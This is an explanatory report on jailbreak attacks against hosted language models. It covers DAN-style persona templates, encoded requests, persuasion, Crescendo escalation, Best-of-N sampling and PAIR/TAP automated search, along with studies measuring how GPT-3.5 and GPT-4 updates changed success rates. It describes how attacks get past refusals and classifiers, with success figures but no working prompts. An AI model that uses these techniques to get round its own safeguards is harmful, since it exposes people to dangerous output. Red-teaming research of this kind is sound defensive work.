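# Prompt attacks on commercial language models, and whether newer models resist them better

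## What is a prompt attack on a hosted language model?

A prompt attack is an attempt to make a language model produce something its provider has tried to block, using only the text that a user can send. Most of the attacks in this report are jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, such as a request for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Users have shared jailbreaks online since the first months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies have been blocking them for about as long.

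A language model is a program that takes in text and generates a reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change the models. OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models instead. A hosted model is one that runs on its provider's servers and that customers use over the internet.

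An attacker can only send text to a hosted model, and the provider can quickly change its defences. Models with published weights are harder to protect. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. Users can also disable any extra monitoring, and the developer cannot patch a weakness after release.

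### Apps, APIs and the names of models

People use a hosted model through an app or an application programming interface (API). In an app such as ChatGPT, the company chooses most of the settings and adds its own instructions. With an API, a developer's program sends text and the name of a model, then receives the reply. Researchers who test attacks mostly use the API because a script can send thousands of prompts and record every answer.

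The model name in a request may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, usually with a date in its name, or to an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. In November 2023, OpenAI's alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the snapshot of June 13 that year. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, preserves the company's notice that the alias would point to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from December 11. A researcher who sent the same jailbreak to gpt-3.5-turbo on December 1 and December 20 would have tested two different models, and might well have attributed any difference in the results to chance.

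Providers still change which model version an alias points to. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its *Models overview* that it typically moved an alias to the newest snapshot within a week of release. OpenAI updated chat-latest, which follows the model used in ChatGPT, on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A name without a date is no longer necessarily an alias. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while gpt-5.6, which also has no date, is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

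Pinning a snapshot keeps the weights constant, but other parts of the system can still change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to update the weights behind an existing model name, but warns that the machinery around the model can change, including the safety classifiers (separate models that screen for harmful content). The company expects such updates to make only minor differences in behaviour, though in tests of attacks a new classifier could account for all of a change in the results. Providers also retire snapshots. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, repeats a notice from OpenAI that API access to four GPT-5 snapshots from 2025 will end on December 10, 2026. After that date, researchers will be unable to test those models through the API and will have to rely on old records to compare them with later ones.

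### What an outsider can see

Someone who uses a hosted model has black-box access, which means they can see its replies but not its weights or internal state. They also can't see the scores that a safety classifier assigns, and they usually can't tell why one request went through and a nearly identical one did not.

How much a hosted model reveals about its defences varies. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that its API gives developers some idea of which defence stopped a request. When a classifier intervenes, the response includes a "refusal" marker and a category such as "cyber". When the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text with no marker, so a testing script has to recognise it from the wording.

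Providers can also intervene in ways that a user cannot detect from the reply. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its policy was to identify requests about developing frontier language models and make the answers less effective without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the outcry, the company's apology and its promise to make the intervention visible. The policy covered a narrow set of requests, but it shows a general difficulty for black-box testing. A vague or useless answer may come from a model that lacks the knowledge, a model that has partly refused, or a safeguard that has weakened the reply without notice, and a tester may not be able to distinguish these from the text alone.

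### The layers a request passes through

Providers use more than one defence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic uses "defense in depth" to mean a stack of safeguards that are each imperfect but together make misuse much harder.

When a user types a message into an app, the model receives it after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places at the start of the conversation. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt supplies current information about the company's products and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Much of a system prompt is unrelated to safety, but the model responds to it along with the user's message, so it can affect how the model handles a doubtful request. Anthropic publishes one version for current models but not others, including those for chats with web search turned on.

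The next defence is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain wherever the model is deployed. Most older, familiar jailbreaks target this defence by presenting a forbidden request in a form that the training did not prepare the model to refuse.

Safety classifiers run alongside the model and check what the user sends, what the model writes, or both. They can stop a reply partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on the Fable models run on every request and check everything the model takes in, including files and search results. When a biology or hacking question triggers a classifier, the app in most cases passes it to a less capable Claude model and labels the answer to show the switch. The API does this only if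 the developer has set it up; otherwise the request ends in a refusal. A tester who misses the switch could attribute the answer to the wrong model.

Classifiers are easy to replace, which matters for any comparison over time. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Fable 5, a model already on sale. The update loosened a safeguard that had been flagging too many harmless questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the change cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Someone who asked the same health question in July and in September could therefore have received answers from different models, even though Fable 5's weights had not changed.

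The outermost layer acts on accounts, and works over days more than on single messages. OpenAI sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organization repeatedly crosses a high threshold, the company returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. It may also delay replies to a suspicious user while it runs further checks, or block that one user. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output appears.

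### Which layers a test measures

A test through the API always covers refusal training and any classifiers the provider runs on API traffic. It does not cover the app's system prompt, which Anthropic, for one, does not apply to the API. The classifiers may also differ from those in another product. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that the safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool.

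Account enforcement is the layer that a test is most likely to miss. An experiment that sends fifty prompts in an afternoon ends long before a seven-day threshold, and a score that treats each reply separately doesn't count the ban that a persistent attacker might have received. The account can also affect replies from the first message. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to accounts that it judges to be higher risk. Approved security researchers can get more permissive treatment. Two testers with different accounts could therefore send identical prompts to the same model and correctly report different results.

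Developers often test only part of the hosted product. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, target the main model without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, and the company notes that they cover only one layer. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether refusal training has improved, but they do not measure the odds that an attack on the actual product will work, which should be lower with the classifiers on. The same model can also be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. A published score may measure the robustness of the model or of the product, and the two can differ.

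### Direct attacks and hidden instructions

In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and writes prompts to get an answer that the provider does not want the model to give.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for the user, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. A job applicant might use white text on a white background to tell any AI system screening the résumé to rate the candidate highly. The recruiter doesn't notice the text and has asked for nothing improper. The attack works when the model fails to distinguish its user's instructions from text that merely looks like instructions, which can happen even when every request involved is harmless.

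This report covers direct attacks, meaning those that come from the user. Developers report results for both direct and indirect attacks, and the numbers can differ a good deal. OpenAI reports that Astra had a 99.79% success rate in resisting indirect injections on one internal test, but that figure doesn't measure how often users' jailbreaks succeed. Other sources use "direct" differently. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the company or of an app's developer, which overlaps with jailbreaking but isn't identical to it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack "direct" if it was developed on the system it targets, and a "transfer" attack if it was developed on another.

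### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, that count as successful attacks. If a tester wraps each of 50 harmful requests in the same jailbreak, sends each one once and gets 5 harmful answers, the ASR is 10%. Some developers instead publish the share of attacks that the model resisted, which is 90% in this example. On that measure, higher is better.

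That 10% depends on the judge, the type of attack and the attack budget. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as a function that takes the reply and the original request and returns 1 or 0, so the success rate is the average of those values. A fixed attack is a prompt, or a way of transforming prompts, prepared in advance and not changed when the model refuses. An adaptive attack revises its prompts in response to the replies, often using a second language model to rewrite them. The attack budget is the number of tries, turns, hours or dollars that the attacker may use. A model that resists a given jailbreak nine times in ten may look safe to someone who tries only once but not to someone who can try many times, which is one reason to consider the attack budgets when comparing success rates.

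Fixed attacks are easy to repeat, so they are the natural way to compare an old model with a new one, but they are also the easiest attacks for a provider to prepare for. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing no longer work on Astra, and a good result on that check partly reflects preparation for those particular jailbreaks.

In a June 2026 incident, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic considered the breach minor because weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That is a very good result against one technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop an attacker who knew about it and tried something else. Every comparison between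 model generations has the same problem. If an old attack fails on a new model, the model may be harder to attack in general, or it may resist only that attack.

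## How do conversational attacks get past a model's refusals?

Refusal training doesn't erase what a model knows or guarantee that it will refuse every harmful request. An attacker can therefore look for a way to phrase the same request that the training didn't cover, or that makes another part of the training outweigh the refusal. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives the usual explanation for these weaknesses. It proposes two causes and tests 30 attack methods, most of them based on those causes, against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

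### Two reasons refusals fail

A commercial model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing (pretraining), then learns to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues call conflicts between these goals "competing objectives". An attacker exploits them by writing a prompt in which refusing would go against the model's pretraining or its training to follow instructions.

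In one of the paper's attacks, the user tells the model to begin its answer with words that refusals rarely follow in ordinary writing. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it and then tends to keep answering rather than refuse. Replacing that opening with a plain greeting, to test whether it mattered, cut GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 22% to 6% on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. A second attack forbids the usual phrases of a refusal, and reversing its instructions cut the rate from 25% to zero. The samples are small (22% of 32 is seven requests), but both results match what the hypothesis predicts.

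The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read harmful requests in a format where it never learned to refuse them. The clearest case was Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests in Base64. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, but 91% of its replies were neither answers nor refusals, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the input.

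Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which doesn't change with size, and a larger model understands more kinds of input, which safety training then has to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument is only about scale and doesn't settle whether a company could make a newer model harder to attack by widening its safety training or adding capable classifiers.

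Results on Claude v1.3 suggest how a narrow fix can fall short. Anthropic appears to have trained that model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed on it. The model even refused a harmless question framed as the same kind of role-play. Yet an attacker free to choose among 28 of the methods tested could have got a harmful answer to each of the 32 requests.

Researchers still use both explanations. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) presents them as the main findings on why jailbreaks work, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the second by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. The 2023 results already suggested this, since the strongest combination reached 94% on GPT-4 while the simple attacks in it mostly stayed below 40%. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of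 Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure insufficiently understood. It tries to refine the account by mapping which domains of language each stage of training covers.

The caution is fair, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and could confirm their ideas only indirectly. Later applications of those ideas can also go beyond the evidence. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) treats fictional framing as a case of competing objectives, in which telling a story takes priority over staying safe. In support, it reports that such framing worked on all the misinformation requests put to GPT-4 but on only a third of those put to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It attributes the gap to GPT-4's stronger creative training. That may be right, but the two models differ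 in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

### Templates shared online

The easiest attack is to copy a prompt that somebody else has already written. With a persona template, the user instructs the model to play a character who is free of the model's usual rules, then adds a request at the end. The best-known family of these templates is DAN, short for "do anything now". They rely mainly on competing objectives, because they include many instructions about staying in character that the model would break by refusing.

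*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of where the early templates came from. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources, made up of Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying largely on the tags users gave them. In a manual check of 400 prompts, three people agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

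The collection traces jailbreaks to 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest of them posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to pass prompts on to public sites, to avoid detection. Others did pass them on, and from September 2023 websites that collect prompts supplied more than three-quarters of the new jailbreaks.

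To see how prompts evolved, Shen and colleagues sorted them by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups circulated for 42 days across two sources, while the 11 larger groups lasted 208 days and reached seven sources. The researchers suggest that effective prompts survive longer because people copy and adapt them. That is plausible, but a group's lifetime is measured from its first prompt to its last, so groups with more prompts will tend to look longer-lived regardless of why people shared them.

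The templates also grew longer. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users seem to have been adding material to get round new defences, though longer prompts didn't work significantly better in the researchers' tests. The original DAN cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had patched against it.

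### Disguised requests

An attacker can also keep the content of a request but change its form, using an encoding such as Base64, a simple cipher, misspellings or split-up words. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also includes translation into languages with little training text. All of these methods exploit mismatched generalisation. They require only a converter or a translation tool, and the same disguise can be reused for any number of requests.

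A disguised request works only if the model can decode it. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of the requests. Newer models can decode more disguises, but the disguise may still make their answers worse. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), jailbreaks tend to reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning, at least in the more capable models. Weaker models mostly fail earlier, at the decoding stage. Reasoning tasks may suffer more because working through a complicated prompt uses capacity the model needs for the task, although the study didn't test this directly. A judge who checks only whether the model answered would miss this drop in quality.

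### Persuasion and gradual escalation

An attacker can use plain language to persuade the model to help, such as by appealing to evidence, authority or a shared purpose. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 such techniques from social science, grouped into 13 strategies. They then trained a version of GPT-3.5 on between 100 and 230 examples to rewrite any harmful request using a named technique. With ten trials per request, the rewritten prompts succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

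A person who writes well could do the same by hand, with no technical knowledge. Zeng and colleagues thought this danger was neglected because most research at the time studied attacks that treated models as software and produced strange-looking text. A persuasive prompt can look much like an honest question from a researcher or a teacher, so a company that trains its model to refuse such prompts risks making it refuse honest questions too.

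Escalation spreads the request over a conversation. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Russinovich and colleagues described a method called Crescendo. The attacker starts with an innocent question on a related topic and builds each message on the model's previous answer, moving a little closer to the goal each time. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small favour become more likely to agree to a large one. No single message has to look especially harmful, and by the later turns the model itself has written much of the relevant material.

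A patient person can carry out these attacks by hand, but researchers usually automate them. In the version *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes, an attacker model writes each message based on the target's last reply and tries again after a refusal. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows only eight turns and at most two "backtracks", in which the attacker withdraws a message and tries another. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allows ten of each. Newer methods are more complex. *THRD* (2026) lists one that explores several conversations at once and another that divides the planning, writing and checking among several AI agents.

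Escalation may be another case of mismatched generalisation, over the length of a conversation instead of the form of the text. The 2025 study tested a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content. A scoring model classified 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the defended model as successes, and the researchers concluded that the defence did not generalise well to conversations of several turns. They also found that scoring models sometimes used a different definition of success from their own, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

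### Repeated sampling

Both of Wei and colleagues' causes concern the content of the prompt, but chance also matters. A hosted model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this. A script makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or altering capitals, and sends each new version to the model until a judge finds a harmful answer or the script reaches its limit on attempts.

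The researchers tested 159 harmful requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt worked on 0.6% of them, 100 altered attempts worked on 41%, and 10,000 worked on 78%. With GPT-4o, 100 altered attempts worked on 50%, in a run that cost $9, and 10,000 worked on 89%. Over 500 attempts on these two models and Gemini 1.5 Pro, altering the prompts produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating them unchanged. But no particular change was reliably effective, since a successful prompt worked only about one time in five when the researchers sent it again.

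If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At *p* = 1%, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts. Real requests vary greatly in difficulty, so the success rate over a set of them rises more slowly, because attacks on the easy ones succeed first. Hughes and colleagues fitted this increase in the attack success rate (ASR) with a power law, −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Under this law, every tenfold increase in attempts brings the success rate predictably closer to 100%. Using the first 1,000 attempts on text, they forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They inferred that the method might eventually work on any request.

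Later work disputes that inference. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no clean power law and proposes a different distribution of difficulty across requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, and had to add a group with zero chance of success to make its statistical model fit. In the same paper, Best-of-N's success rate against an unprotected Llama model rose from 11% on the first attempt to 89% within 100, but with a defence called SAGE it rose no higher than 3%. A hundred attempts can't distinguish a request that is impossible from one that works once in 50,000 tries, so whether success rates eventually reach a limit is still an open question. That distinction may matter little to an attacker who pays for each query and risks an account ban.

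### Automated search

Unlike Best-of-N, a search attack uses the model's refusals to revise its prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop, called PAIR. An attacker model writes a prompt, the program sends it to the target, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a revised prompt. Each new prompt starts a fresh conversation with the target, whereas Crescendo keeps all the earlier turns in the same conversation.

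Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these lines of refinement for each request, with at most three attempts in each, or up to 90 queries in total. PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 harmful requests to GPT-4, using 23.7 queries per success, but never succeeded on Claude 2. On Vicuna, a weaker model with published weights, a success took ten queries and about half a minute, and cost less than three cents.

Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a method that replaces the single line of revisions with a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of every remaining prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards off-topic revisions before they reach the target. The program sends the rest, scores the replies, and keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. PAIR is essentially the same procedure with one branch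 and no discarding.

TAP could send up to 400 queries with four branches, ten survivors and ten rounds, but it usually stopped far sooner. On GPT-4 it succeeded on 90% of 50 requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR in the same test. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with each feature removed in turn. Removing branching cut success from 84% to 48%, so branching accounts for most of the extra jailbreaks. Removing the topic check, which discards prompts early, cut success only to 72% but more than doubled the number of queries.

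The two papers report different figures for PAIR on GPT-4, which is to be expected because the researchers used different GPT-4 snapshots, requests, attacker models and judges. Chao and colleagues also averaged queries over successful attacks only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failures. Query counts vary even more between targets. TAP used an average of 116.2 queries against Claude 3 Opus and succeeded on 60% of requests.

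Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost of TAP at under $3 per request on the hosted models they tested. *PAL* (2024) estimated $5.20 for 92 queries, but assumed that the search always runs to its end. These prices are old, and attacks have probably become easier to run since. In Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, open-weight models with their refusals removed wrote the attacks on local hardware, without a human expert. Successful searches usually needed only one or two revisions.

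### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The table orders the attack families roughly by the effort they take. Except for the turn limits for escalation, the figures come from tests on models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how much effort the same attacks would take today.

| Family | Skill | Queries per request | Money | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona templates | Copying and pasting | One per template | Almost none | Fixed |
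| Encodings, rare languages | Using a converter or translator | One per disguise | Almost none | Fixed |
| Persuasive reframing | Good writing, or a trained paraphraser | Up to 10 | Low | Fixed, unless the attacker reacts to replies |
| Gradual escalation | Patience, or an attacker model | Up to 8 or 10 turns, plus retries | Low by hand | Adaptive |
| Repeated sampling | A short script and a judge | 100 to 10,000 | $9 for a 100-attempt run on GPT-4o | Fixed |
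| Automated search | Setting up an attacker model and a judge | At most 90 (PAIR) or 400 (TAP) | Under $3 (TAP) | Adaptive |

Repeated sampling is a fixed attack even though it sends thousands of different prompts, because the script doesn't use the model's replies to choose its changes. The "adaptive attack" in *Jailbroken* is also a set of fixed attacks by this definition, since it counts a success whenever any of 28 prepared methods works. Persuasion is a borderline case. Zeng and colleagues trained their paraphraser on prompts that had worked before, but a tester who sends its output once, as Franco did, is running a fixed attack.

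An adaptive attack becomes a fixed one when someone reuses a prompt it found. Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much less effective this makes it by taking 45 prompts that TAP had found against GPT-4 and sending them unchanged to other models. Only 31 worked on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, even though the researchers counted a success if any of the judge's ten verdicts was positive. A new TAP search against GPT-4o succeeded on 94% of requests and needed an average of only 16.2 queries, fewer than against GPT-4. Testing only the old prompts would therefore have made GPT-4o seem harder to break than GPT-4.

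## Did updates in 2023 and 2024 make known attacks fail?

The updates mostly made known attacks fail. Between March 2023 and February 2024, OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stopped many of the jailbreaks that users were sharing online, but attacks that used new prompts written for each target lost much less of their effect. The evidence comes from the first studies to run the same attacks on successive versions of a hosted model. Newer models have since replaced every model in those studies, so the success rates don't describe anything on sale today. The designs are still worth understanding because later comparisons often reuse them and share their weaknesses.

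### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. They collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a website where users voted for the best ones, and wrote 40 questions covering eight kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited. They then sent every combination to each model five times. This took 31,200 queries and cost about $400, and the researchers judged the replies by hand. Each model faced 1,950 attempts in each category, with these numbers of successes:

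| Category | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning or lobbying | 1,950 | 1,950 | None |
| High-risk government decisions | 1,950 | 1,950 | None |
| Fraud and deception | 1,711 | 1,491 | 12.9% |
| Privacy violations | 1,684 | 1,367 | 18.8% |
| Illegal activities | 1,683 | 1,358 | 19.3% |
| Adult content | 1,647 | 1,354 | 17.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1,546 | 1,286 | 16.8% |
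| Harmful content, such as harassment | 1,432 | 882 | 38.4% |

Overall, the success rate was 87.2% on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4, but its tables show that this is a slip.)

The first two rows raise both averages. GPT-4 answered every question in those categories without any jailbreak, including one about how to target young voters, so there was no restriction for the prompts to bypass. Without those rows, the rates are 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore harder to jailbreak wherever OpenAI enforced its rules, but copying a prompt from a public website still worked about two times in three. Liu and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 was more resistant because it better understood the meaning of its own output, but they had no way to test this.

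The study's results also suggest that it is hard to tell a blocked prompt from a badly written one. Version 5.0 of the DAN persona succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI having noticed the older versions and started to block them. But they list the same creation date, February 25, 2023, for versions 5.0 and 7.0, so the later version may have been better written.

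### One famous prompt, before and after an update

Measuring the effect of an update requires two versions of the same model, not two separate models sold at the same time, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of each of these models. They wrote 100 sensitive questions and asked each one both plainly and inside AIM, a persona template that had the most votes on the same website. They set the models to vary their wording very little and labelled the replies by hand.

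With the template, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June. For plain questions, GPT-4's rate fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. The GPT-3.5 changes of four and six questions could easily be noise, but GPT-4's drop of 47 questions with the template is far too large to be.

Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, and the drop on plain questions supports this, since blocking one template wouldn't affect questions asked without it. But they also found that GPT-4 had become much worse at following instructions of all kinds. In March it followed an instruction not to apologise or mention being an AI on 74% of the sensitive questions, and in June on 19%. Persona templates rely on the model following instructions, so a model that follows them less often will resist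 these templates better, even if it has become no better at recognising harm. GPT-4 had also become less likely to answer questions in general, answering 98% of an ordinary opinion survey in March and only 22% in June.

A drop in the success rate of the most popular jailbreak on a public website is also poor evidence about other jailbreaks, because companies are most likely to know about that one.

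### The November 2023 snapshot

Shen and colleagues tested far more prompts and added a third version of GPT-3.5. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks in their collection, 55 in all. They combined each prompt with each of 390 questions on 13 prohibited topics and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 queries. They also tried 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller groups. The table gives the share of attempts that got an answer from each version.

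| | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Prompts from large groups, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Prompts from large groups, best prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Prompts from small groups, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Prompts from small groups, best prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw on GPT-3.5. But after the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts from large groups, including the previously most effective ones, worked less than 10% of the time.

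The November snapshot answered 42% of the questions when the researchers asked them plainly, but only 10% when they wrapped them in a well-known jailbreak, so the jailbreaks had become counterproductive. The answer rate for plain questions (first row) barely changed from 41% in March, but this doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing new about harmful requests. The plain questions left little room for improvement where it mattered, because GPT-3.5 was already refusing about 95% of those about illegal activity in March. Much of the 41% came from topics such as political lobbying and legal opinions, where it had never refused much.

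A simpler check by Shen and colleagues is more convincing. They put harmless questions, such as a request to add one and one, inside the prompts that no longer worked, and the November snapshot still refused, so the template rather than the question was triggering the refusals. They concluded that OpenAI may have added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts without announcing it.

They then tried to get round the safeguard by translating the old prompts into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, or inserting random typing errors. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%. Typing errors in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original score. The safeguard therefore depended partly on the exact text, but none of these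 methods brought the average back to June's 67%. Rewording may have damaged the prompts, or the update may have done more than recognise familiar text.

Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. Two came from Discord, where some users kept prompts private, and one from the prompt-sharing website FlowGPT. Three prompts are too few to show that OpenAI blocked only the prompts it had seen, and the other obscure prompts mostly failed too. Their average success rate fell to 16%, which is hard to explain if OpenAI had only made a list of famous jailbreaks. Either the safeguard recognised features that many templates share, or OpenAI had collected a great many templates.

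### Prompts written afresh for each target

All the attacks so far used fixed prompts. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared a fixed attack with a method that makes its own prompts across three snapshots of GPT-3.5, using the same 390 questions and almost equal budgets for both.

For the fixed attack, Takemoto paired each question with 24 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and counted a success if any of them produced an answer. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

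In the other method, the target model rephrases the question in less disturbing language. A script sends the rephrased question to the model as a new request, and a judge model decides whether the reply answers the original question. If it doesn't, the target model rephrases the text again. After five rounds, the script starts again from a fresh version of the question, with a limit of 25 rewrites. The method's success rate stayed above 80% on all three snapshots. In November it was 81.0%, and successful attacks needed 4.1 attempts on average.

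The two results differ because once OpenAI blocks one of the 24 shared prompts, that prompt stops working permanently, whereas the rewriting method starts again on every snapshot. If the model refuses one phrasing, the script tries another. An update would lower this method's success rate only if it made the model refuse nearly every phrasing the script can find in 25 tries. The fixed attack therefore measures how much of a known list has stopped working, while the rewriting attack comes closer to measuring whether modest effort will still get an answer.

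Takemoto's method is only weakly adaptive. It tries again after a failure but, unlike PAIR, doesn't use the reply to decide what to change. Fitting the prompt to the target still mattered. Attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 81.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompts, but 65.1% when Gemini-Pro did. Attacks on Gemini-Pro succeeded 83.3% of the time when Gemini-Pro rewrote the prompts, but 67.1% when GPT-3.5 did. Since each model was the better rewriter for attacks on itself, a difference in general rewriting ability can't explain both results.

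The attacks' success rates differed most on the most serious requests. The November version of GPT-3.5 answered no questions about illegal activity when asked plainly. The shared prompts got answers to 10% of those questions, PAIR to 27% and the rewriting method to 60%. On a separate set of 50 harmful requests, the shared prompts succeeded on 8% and the rewriting method on 80%. For GPT-4's November version, the figures were 2% and 88%, so testing with only the shared prompts would have made that model seem almost fully resistant.

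Takemoto also tested the effect of one known change, a reminder to behave responsibly placed before and after the user's message. On GPT-3.5, the reminder cut the success rate of the shared prompts from 51.3% to 35.9%, but that of the rewriting method only from 81.0% to 75.4%. This weak defence involved no retraining, yet it produced a milder version of the pattern seen across the snapshots.

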